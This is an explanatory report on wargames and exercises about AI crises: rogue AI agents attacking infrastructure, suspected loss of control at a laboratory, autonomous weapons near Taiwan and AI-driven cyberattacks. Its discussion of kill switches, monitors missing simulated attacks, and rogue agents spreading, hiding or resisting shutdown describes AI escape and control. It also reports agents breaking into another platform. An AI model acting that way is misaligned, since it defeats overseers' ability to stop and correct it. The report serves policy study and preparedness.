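The attack in turn 1 hits cyber-physical systems, which are machines and equipment that computers control, such as driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Besides the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, the attack causes disruptions across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

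The attacks abroad are weak evidence of who is responsible. If Chinese systems also failed, that would suggest Beijing was not behind the attacks, but a government could damage a few of its own machines to hide its role.

In turn 2, a week later, players learn that AI agents are responsible and are weakening economies and armed forces around the world. RAND deliberately combined AI-enabled attack and loss of control in one scenario. At least at first, a runaway agent would act through computer networks, as a hostile state's hackers do, so the early evidence of either might look much the same.

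The script gave players a firm answer within a week, whereas a real investigation could take months and end with intelligence agencies disagreeing. Their turn 2 advice is therefore better evidence of what officials might do once they are sure that an AI is responsible than of what they would do if they were only 60 percent sure.

### Three suspects

In all four runs, players spent part of turn 1 discussing who was the most likely attacker. Their advice, especially on how to treat China, depended heavily on the answer.

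| Suspected attacker | What players would want to do | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Partner whose rapid help is needed |

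Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If the President sent ships and aircraft towards Taiwan, Chinese leaders would reasonably prepare for war. They would also be very reluctant to tell American engineers which Chinese networks the agents had entered, since an enemy could use that information to decide where to strike. Without that information, neither country could tell how far the agents had spread.

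Cooperating first would be dangerous if China turned out to be the attacker. American officials might tell China which of its attacks had worked and which systems were still exposed. Chinese forces would also gain time to act around Taiwan while the United States treated China as a partner.

Trying one response and then switching to the other could also make the crisis worse. If the number of infected machines doubled every day, a government that spent a week preparing for war with China before discovering its mistake would face 128 times as many infected machines as when it started. It would also have to ask China for help after threatening it.

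As a compromise, the President could raise the readiness of American forces without moving them towards China, and call Beijing privately to explain why. The back channel that players wanted in all four runs would make this easier, but it would have to be set up before the crisis. If Washington proposed one while its forces were on alert, Chinese officials might well suspect a trick.

The three explanations can also overlap. A Chinese company might have built the agents and then lost control of them, or terrorists might have released agents they could no longer direct. Players wanted to be able to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell whether an attack was intentional or an accident. But investigators might trace the code to a laboratory in Shenzhen within days and still not know whether anyone there had meant to attack Los Angeles. If Washington treated an accident as an act of war,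 it would be fighting the government that probably knew most about the agents.

Players in every run suggested spending more on rapid attribution. But much of the evidence would be on private companies' networks, so the government would depend on those companies for information. Many players also noted that most AI experts work in the private sector. Some suggested building a team inside government, while others preferred an arrangement for getting help from AI laboratories at short notice. The second option would probably be quicker to set up, but a laboratory might have to investigate an attack by its own model.

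Players in all four runs also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't tell, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Combined with the attribution problem, this is worrying because officials who know very little could be both more willing to use force and more likely to use it against the wrong country. Finding the vulnerability that the attackers exploited would help even if nobody knew who they were, because engineers could then see which other machines had the same flaw and start protecting them.

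### What can be done without knowing?

Players identified three kinds of no-regret action:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

The government might still regret the disruption these measures cause. If it isolates a data centre that turns out to be clean, the hospitals and businesses that depend on it will have lost service for nothing. But officials wouldn't have to reverse any of the three measures if they learned that the attacker was a terrorist group rather than an AI. The measures also do little to provoke China, since they all take place at home.

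Players also wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it, but didn't know where to start. They used the US Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors as a first list. That list is too coarse because it includes energy as a sector but doesn't specify which substations to disconnect.

Disconnecting systems also causes damage. For example, taking a water plant offline may protect it from the agents, but the neighbourhood still loses its water if staff can no longer work the pumps by hand. Players expected their emergency measures to have large economic and social effects, and asked for estimates of them. By turn 2, players in all four runs thought the agents had probably compromised much critical infrastructure beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

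### Switching machines off

The most drastic option in turn 1 was a general shutdown of cyber-physical systems. Players in every run doubted that the United States could do this, so they became interested in shutting down only the riskiest systems. Even that would require the government to know which systems were in use and where, and to be able to reach the companies that made or operated them. A few of those companies would be abroad, since some of the robots would be imports.

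Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines. Agents that have taken over a delivery robot's software may be able to ignore a shutdown command sent over the network. A switch that cuts the power doesn't depend on the software, although somebody may have to walk up to the robot and press it.

Smith and colleagues mention the security and civil-rights objections to such switches only briefly, but both are easy to work out. A switch that lets the government stop every car of a certain model would attract hackers, who could use it to cause the kind of chaos it was meant to prevent. A government could also misuse it, for example by stopping cars on their way to a protest. Switches that work only by hand largely avoid both problems, but they would be slow to use on a million vehicles. Any version fast enough for this crisis would need strict rules about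 who could use it and a way to check afterwards that users had followed them.

Since these games, AI companies have worked on ways of stopping the AI itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is still no single switch for turning off a powerful system, because such systems run across many computers. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

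A pause only works if monitoring detects the problem. Axios also reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched.

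Other controls cut off what an agent needs. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, the keys it uses to get into other systems. Operators can block anything from a single request to a whole company's account. In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence.

None of these would have given the Robot Insurgency players everything they wanted. OpenAI can pause agents on its own computers, and a MuleSoft customer can block agents it manages, but in turn 2 the agents are running on other people's machines. Licensed chips might make it possible to stop them there, if the agents depend on such chips and countries agree to build the licensing into all of them. Switching off a robot that the agents had taken over could save lives in the street, but it would not necessarily stop the agents elsewhere in the network.

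### Fighting the agents or talking to them

In turn 2, players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined the extreme end of that range. Vermeer, who had also worked on Robot Insurgency, chose three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

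An electromagnetic pulse might leave well-shielded computers working while wrecking the power grid that people need to survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Shutting down the internet would probably need the help of many governments and companies because the network has so much redundancy. People would then have to coordinate their response without it. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it. The specialised AI tools remain speculative, and they too might escape control.

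Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thought they were likely to be a critical part of an overall strategy. They are also much easier to prepare and reverse. But they work best while the agents are still in a few places, which is another reason a quick diagnosis in the first week would be valuable.

In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. They wanted a plan for continuing to develop and deploy defensive AI while under attack. Such a plan could conflict with their own no-regret list, because the data centres that officials isolate may be the ones the defenders need. A government could resolve this conflict in advance by setting aside protected computers for defensive AI.

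Players also had to judge what the agents wanted, although the agents never communicated with them. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's possible motives and psychology, so that people could try to communicate with it. Its motives could also affect how to fight it. If the agents are carrying out an old instruction that nobody cancelled, for instance, people might be able to find and withdraw it. If they are trying to avoid being shut down, a failed attack might make them hide better or do more damage.

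Treating this as a psychological problem assumes there is something like one mind to understand. The scenario has many agents spreading around the world, yet Smith and colleagues often write of "a rogue AI agent". Persuading one agent might help with the rest if they share a goal and coordinate, but if they are thousands of separate copies that have diverged, an agreement with one might have no effect on the others. Players also wanted rules of engagement for when and how the government may attack this new sort of opponent. Those rules would depend partly on whether the agents act together.

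In turn 2, players still worried that China or another rival would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this while the country dealt with the agents. So they wanted to warn Beijing off and ask for its help in the same week, even when they knew that China hadn't launched the attack. They also wanted a plan for arranging international cooperation quickly, because they didn't think the scenario allowed enough time to set it up from scratch.

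### What should the public do?

Two groups chose to discuss how the public would react. In turn 1 they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with the government's response. In turn 2 they considered what people might do to protect themselves after learning that AI agents had infected much of the world's infrastructure.

Some players thought the danger was serious enough to justify a kind of civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy machines that could hurt them. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy systems the country needed to end the crisis, and might make the damage worse. The two groups never settled what civilians should do, but they agreed that the government would need to give clear messages.

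A message to the public would have to depend on the type of machine. Asking people to unplug a household robot is easy and fairly safe. Asking them to smash delivery vehicles is much riskier, because few people can tell whether agents have taken over a given vehicle, and some would attack vehicles carrying medicine. If the agents may control the phone network, people will also want to know how to tell whether a message is genuine.

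### A suspected accident at an AI laboratory

Players in the exercises of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, faced an earlier and less certain stage of such a crisis. The first exercise took place on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies in Washington. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that participants first heard a briefing on the institute's research into AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory.

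The scenario then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and indications that China might have achieved AGI. An official would have to consider whether the laboratory had suffered an accident, whether a foreign service had caused it, and whether someone was using the confusion to hide something else. Players had to check the intelligence, contain the problem and choose a proportionate response within legal and ethical limits.

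Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors, including China. Someone could therefore speak for Beijing and react to what the Americans did, which RAND's fixed script doesn't allow. This makes the exercise better for exploring how an appeal for help might go wrong, but it also makes groups harder to compare.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and he thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. The Robot Insurgency players' requests suggest the more modest approach of writing separate plans for tasks such as shutting down infrastructure or contacting other governments. Officials could use several of these plans in an IST-style crisis before they knew what had happened at the laboratory.

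Members of IST's working group on AI risk suspected that AI laboratories and researchers were absorbed in the details of loss of control, while policymakers often didn't know what the term meant. IST ran the exercises partly to test this. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two exercises revealed a real gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences. The project, funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, also led IST to propose a scale of warning levels for loss of control.

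After the second exercise, in June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded more broadly that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind the abilities of current and near-future AI models (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). In May 2025 it had written more cautiously that existing crisis models "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats.

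The exercises support the finding about knowledge better than the one about monitoring. An organiser can observe directly that experienced officials can't say what a loss of control would involve. Whether a laboratory's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model is a technical question that requires testing the monitoring itself, as Anthropic and METR did. A tabletop exercise can still show that officials wouldn't know whom to call when the monitor raised an alarm. IST has published much less about its teams' decisions than RAND has, and it describes the June session only in general terms, so outsiders can't easily check how it reached the broader conclusion.

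### Who else has rehearsed this?

Few public exercises from 2025 and 2026 centred on uncontrolled AI. The European sessions that Shamir and colleagues ran were about criminals misusing AI models. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian workshop, lists losing control to a rogue superintelligence as one risk among several. Governments may have held classified exercises, but most of what outsiders can learn about exercises on uncontrolled AI comes from the two RAND and IST projects.

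British ministers have not mentioned a rehearsal when answering questions about their preparations. In February 2026 an MP asked whether loss of control would appear in the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of major risks. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the science department's AI risk register already included such scenarios and that the 2025 national register refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to parliamentary records republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Governments usually handle chronic risks, which are longer-term challenges, through policy over several years, but a loss of control like the one in Robot Insurgency would need an emergency response within hours.

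Another question that month was about how government departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a junior science minister, answered by describing research at the UK AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is mostly about preventing a loss of control, and he did not say which department would take charge if prevention failed.

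A US Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse describes senators questioning researchers and legal experts about safeguards and developers' liability. Lawmakers can learn what experts recommend at a hearing, but nobody there has to make a decision with bad information and little time.

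Written plans are similarly scarce. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) made proposals for governments and developers, but Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do after an AI has begun operating outside human control.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying reporting by Axios, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories privately rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. The Robot Insurgency players wanted these firms, among others, to help analyse the agents. If the companies and the government rehearse separately, each may count on the other to do something it has never agreed to do, such as ordering a data centre offline or telling Beijing that an American model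 has escaped.

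## How could military AI start or worsen a US–China crisis?

An AI-enabled weapon could start a crisis between the United States and China by accidentally killing people. Since 2023, the Hoover Institution has asked national security experts how they would respond to such an accident near Taiwan. Their advice depended on how China behaved afterwards, but the weapon's tested accuracy had no measurable effect on whether they wanted to use it. Even without controlling a weapon, AI could lead to war by giving officials a false picture of what the other side is doing, or by making one government fear that its rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless.

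### An accident near Taiwan

The Hoover game ran from August 2023 to November 2024 with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities, according to its archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results, mainly to compare people with language models that played the same game. Its first version covered 107 experts, and the latest covers 214, in 48 teams.

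In the scenario, the United States promises Taiwan new missiles, China rehearses an invasion, and an American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia, fishing crews who act for the state, crowd around the warships. When a damaged American destroyer tries to return to port, militia crews fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra guards. They hit nobody, and the American commander doesn't fire back. The sailors can't keep track of so many boats and aircraft, so the commander asks permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group. The system can choose targets and fire by itself, or leave the final decision to a person. It is 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat when it works alone, because it fires faster.

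The players acted as deputy cabinet officials. The President gave them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, they chose rules for opening fire, which ranged from shooting at any Chinese vessel close to the group to holding fire no matter what. They also decided how much control to give the AI.

Hoover told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. It also varied the crew's training, giving some teams a crew that had practised with the system under stress and others a crew with only basic training.

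In the second move, the President has switched the system on, regardless of what the players advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer linked to the system opens fire on militia boats and kills some of the fishermen aboard. Each team then faces one of two scenarios. In one, Beijing condemns the shooting and announces live-fire exercises, but it also calls for calm and withdraws its boats. In the other, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the sea and air around the island.

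Only China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the experts chose. It is worrying that the system's accuracy did not. Over 300 encounters, the system would get about 9 wrong at 97 percent accuracy and about 60 wrong at 80 percent. Not every error would mean firing at the wrong boat, but officials ought to be much more reluctant to rely on the less accurate version. But if Hoover split the teams evenly, only about 24 saw each level of accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Teams that wanted a person to approve every shot might also reasonably have cared less about accuracy.

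Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 percent chance of choosing them again in the second, compared with a 65 percent chance of choosing them for teams that began with restraint. That doesn't mean most of the restrained teams ended up wanting a war. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of actions is subjective, and for the second move it counts everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and deterring China. The gap between the two groups is more informative, but it could exist because an aggressive first step is hard to reverse or because some teams had more hawks.

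### The same crisis from Beijing's side

Hoover has since used a version of the scenario in which the AI system belongs to China. The journalist Joshua Keating described an autumn 2025 session of this version for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Players advised Xi as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

This system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Keating's group let the fleet use it, but only in a mode that required a human order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed several people aboard. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

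Every group in that session required a person to approve the use of force, known as keeping a "human in the loop", and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse. The accident was scripted, so their caution couldn't prevent it. Outside a game, human approval should prevent some mistaken shots, though a malfunction might bypass the person or the person might approve a bad recommendation in a hurry. The session is also weak evidence of how Chinese generals would act, since Washington staffers and China specialists played them.

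Commanders would be tempted to let AI systems act without human approval because waiting for it takes time. If both sides did so, each system could react to the other before anyone understood what was happening. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who compares this risk to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped nearly 9 percent off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Prices recovered in less than an hour, but military losses such as a sunk ship would be permanent.

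AI could also give the other side less time to decide how to respond. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, imagines an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventional long-range missile. The launch fails, so an AI system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This may be the most efficient choice, but Chinese commanders would have seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

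### Should one side adopt safety rules alone?

The US and Chinese navies plan to use many more uncrewed craft, which creates more chances for collisions and misread intentions. CNAS and Hoover studied this risk in a tabletop exercise that Tom Shugart, a CNAS researcher and retired submarine commander, wrote up in March 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the players faced a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers had deployed large numbers of small submarines, surface vessels and aerial drones. Some were controlled by AI, and others by remote operators who had a poor view of the craft's surroundings. Naval history and Chinese doctrine also gave commanders a reason to strike first.

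Existing rules don't suit uncrewed craft well. Some require precautions that a vessel with no crew can't take, such as keeping a lookout, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Shugart therefore drafted several options, from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then broke them.

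One objection to one-sided rules is that they could favor China. American drones would keep their distance while Chinese drones crowded them, and if the first shot is decisive, the side that holds back could lose. Shugart answers that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would also put pressure on Beijing and let Washington set the terms of later talks. Even if Chinese drones behaved dangerously, American ones wouldn't add to the confusion. Breaking Defense compares this to driving, where a careful driver may still meet a reckless one but will have fewer accidents than if both were reckless.

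The comparison works well for collisions that neither side wants, but less well for deliberate harassment, such as when Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea. A Chinese captain who knew that American drones always turned away could use this to push them out of disputed waters. The rules would therefore need exceptions, and the US Navy might not want to publish all of them. Shugart's first answer also somewhat weakens the case for a declaration, because if American craft would follow the rules anyway, most of the safety benefit would exist without one. The declaration would mainly help Chinese crews know what to expect, which is still useful when they have seconds to decide whether an approaching drone is attacking.

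### A false report about a ship

The Hoover games ask officials how much control an AI weapon should have, but in spring 2026 the US military had a close call in which AI controlled no weapon. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode that September. The extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) describe armed personnel preparing to board and military planes already in the air. Officials only then looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

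The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". That is hard to judge, because China might have answered a boarding with a protest rather than force, but boarding a ship over cargo that nobody had properly checked would have been a serious risk.

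Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, attributes the mistake to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

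Requiring human approval for every use of force would not have been enough here, because the person giving approval could have read the same false report. Officials avoided the boarding because someone checked the evidence, and an exercise could test whether players would do the same. Players usually accept their briefing as true, since the game can't proceed if they dispute everything in it. Hoover could warn them that some reports may be wrong, give half the teams an AI-written report with a false claim, and count how many ask about its source before recommending action.

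AI might also give bad advice even when its information is accurate. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes tests of language models on foreign-policy crises. The Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about as often. All three are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to the models officials might consult today. CSIS's proposal to test any model for such tendencies before officials use it in a crisis is still sensible, because a newer model could have different biases that nobody has measured.

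### Why would anyone strike first?

Governments sometimes start wars because they think their position will only get worse. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that if China or the United States believed the other was close to superintelligence, it might fear subjugation, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. RAND's two-player game Breakwater is about instability in the US–China AI rivalry.

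A simple example shows how the fear works. Suppose Chinese leaders put the cost of losing the AI race at 100, and let *p* be the probability that the United States is about to win it. If they wait, their expected loss is 100*p*. They could instead sabotage American data centres. That would halve the chance of losing but provoke retaliation that costs 20, so their expected loss would be 20 + 50*p*. Sabotage is the better choice when

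20 + 50*p* < 100*p*, or *p* > 40 percent.

If Chinese leaders put *p* at 30 percent, the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 35 from sabotage, so they wait. Suppose the United States then moves its leading AI project to a secret site, only to protect it from spies. Chinese leaders can no longer see the project's progress, fear the worst and raise their estimate to 50 percent. The expected loss is now 50 from waiting and 45 from sabotage, so they attack, even though China would still have preferred that neither side attack.

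American officials who expect Chinese sabotage have a reason to disable China's cyber forces first, and Chinese leaders who anticipate this have even less reason to wait. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the whole race between the two countries. Its simplest version is again the prisoner's dilemma, with sabotage in place of racing. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because a country that expects to face its rival again often has a reason to cooperate. Perhaps that reason disappears when one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to retaliate.

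Mazarr proposes combining restraint, assurance and resilience, and the example shows why each might help. Restraint by the leading country, or believable assurances about its progress, would lower *p*. Resilience would make losing the race less terrible. If the loss were 60 instead of 100, Chinese leaders would wait until *p* passed 67 percent, so the secret site would no longer be enough to make them attack. Protecting the data centres could help even more, because sabotage that cut the chance of losing by only a tenth would never be worth the retaliation. However, protection takes time, and a rival that sees its opportunity disappearing has a reason to attack before the work is finished.

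The example also assumes that leaders can estimate *p*. CNAS identifies a phase in which one state is close to AGI and the other is not, but warns that AGI's arrival might be gradual or impossible to observe. A government might then act on a false alarm, or never become frightened enough to act.

Players sometimes reason this way, as some did in RAND's Two Moonshots. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments such as China and the United States. Teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leading team from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players may be more willing to attack than real leaders because they won't suffer the retaliation.

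### Where have Chinese experts taken part?

The Hoover experts came from many countries, but Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaned towards an American perspective. Games like these provide little evidence of how Chinese officials would react to an accident, and Chinese officials may have equally mistaken ideas about Americans. Joint exercises could help correct misconceptions on both sides.

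Chinese experts have taken part in Track II talks, where people outside government explore ideas that officials may later adopt. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of Track II talks with laying the groundwork for that agreement. The agreement would not have covered the accident in Hoover's game, which involved a ship's conventional defences.

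A US–China expert dialogue went further in September 2026. Its members warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, as Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals: put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over consequential cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Officials have discussed AI too. It was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House that month, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

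The proposals are public, but it is not publicly clear whether the members of these dialogues have played through a crisis together. This matters because people who agree on a rule in a quiet meeting might ignore it after their own sailors have died. A joint exercise could begin with the Hoover accident, with Americans and Chinese playing their own governments, connected by a hotline.

Such a session would soon expose the hotline's main weakness, which is that a call can't prove an attack was accidental. After the shooting, an American official would call Beijing to say that the AI had malfunctioned, but the official would say the same if the attack were deliberate. The Chinese team would want proof, such as the system's records of what it detected and who approved the shot. The American team would have to decide, preferably before the call, how much of a secret weapon's data to show a rival.

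## What happens when a rival state attacks with AI-driven cyber weapons?

Four recent exercises have simulated cyberattacks by a rival state, and in most of them the hackers used AI. Players in RAND's exercise wanted to get hold of the enemy's AI model or disrupt it. In another, members of Congress spread their defences widely and lost ground where those defences were thin. The US Army's exercise left open the question of when AI agents should be allowed to defend its networks without waiting for human approval. It is still unclear who would protect the privately owned ports, railways and software firms that American forces would need in a war.

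### What AI adds to a cyberattack

Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber weapons have nearly always had smaller, tactical uses, despite their reputation as strategic weapons that can do broad and lasting damage to a country. Attackers couldn't confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to follow complex secrecy rules, and could rarely assemble enough experts for a sophisticated, large-scale attack. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

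If that is right, a state could soon attack far more targets at once but still be unsure what the attacks would do. Exercises tend to leave out this uncertainty. A designer can write that an attack closes a port for four days, but a real attack might close it for an afternoon or accidentally cut power to a nearby hospital.

The exercises whose crisis date is public set it in 2027, and the AI-driven cyber weapons in these scenarios are more plausible than that date. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to match the best American cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Representative Michael McCaul, who played in the congressional game, put the gap at three to five months, DiMolfetta reported. But American spy agencies judged this year that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027.

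Sean Lawson, a critic of this kind of forecasting, argues more broadly in *The Day After 2* (2026) that cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. He was writing about the AI companies' private rehearsals, but RAND's 1995 exercises on attacks against power, finance and air traffic would fit his timeline. He is right that a frightening scenario is not evidence that the attack will happen, but it can still reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to disconnect a port's computers.

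### RAND's Cyber Surprise

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Cyber Surprise Scenario*, a RAND wargame report by George Hage and colleagues, China fields an AI system for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. Across six runs, players favoured aggressive responses and wanted to acquire the model or disrupt it, but they disagreed about disclosure and allies. This account relies on a machine-written summary of the report, so the details need some caution. Schrolle (2026), in *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik*, lists the report's publication date as 9 March 2026.

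RAND designs each scenario in the series to be both an acute crisis and a signpost in AI development. In Cyber Surprise, the model was an immediate threat to American networks and a sign that China was further ahead in AI than Washington had thought.

This would push people towards aggression because better defence looks hopeless in the short run if a model finds weaknesses faster than engineers can repair them. Getting a copy of the model would let American engineers run it against their own networks and fix whatever it found. Disrupting the original would give them more time to do so. But the two aims can conflict, because a spy quietly copying the model needs the Chinese computers to keep running and their owners to suspect nothing.

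Disrupting the rival's model would also be much harder than it sounds in a tabletop exercise. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains that every operation requires gaining access to a particular network and keeping it long enough to prepare an attack for that target. China makes access scarce by filtering traffic at its borders, imposing security rules on network operators and replacing foreign technology with its own. If the President ordered an attack on the model, it might take many months to prepare, or nobody might have the access to carry it out. Even a successful attack might destroy one copy and miss others, and it would start a cyber conflict with a country that, in this scenario, has the better weapon.

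The players' disagreement about disclosure is also hard to resolve. If the government tells companies what the model can do, they can protect their most exposed systems. But the warning could show Beijing how much American intelligence knows, and might end any chance of copying the model. Officials could compromise by telling companies what to fix without explaining why, but a railway might reasonably refuse to suspend a service without an explanation.

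Deciding whether to tell allies is similarly difficult. Their networks are probably exposed too, and they may have intelligence or access that the United States lacks. But each government that learns the secret makes a leak more likely. Allies might also object to an American strike, as Japan might if it expected China to retaliate against Japanese companies.

Players in Cyber Surprise knew which country had the weapon. In cyber war games that CSIS ran without a focus on AI, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), uncertainty about the attacker made responses slower and more tentative. One player described having to "hurry up and wait". In Robot Insurgency, players who couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming leaned towards using force. Together, these results suggest that officials may be most aggressive when they know who the enemy is but not what it will do next, which is roughly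 the situation players faced in Cyber Surprise.

### Congress plays against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a wargame with a more active enemy for members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. The players included McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat. Reporters had to leave before play began so that people could speak freely. The account of what happened therefore comes from the organisers, in CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

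The crisis begins in summer 2027, when China holds its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantines the island. American officials can't tell whether Beijing wants to intimidate Taiwan, blockade it or invade. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that would carry American forces to the Pacific. Some attacks cause disruption immediately, while others seem meant to preserve access for later use.

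The lawmakers played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. The five traditional targets were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credentials, misinformation, sensors, logistics software, and prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent.

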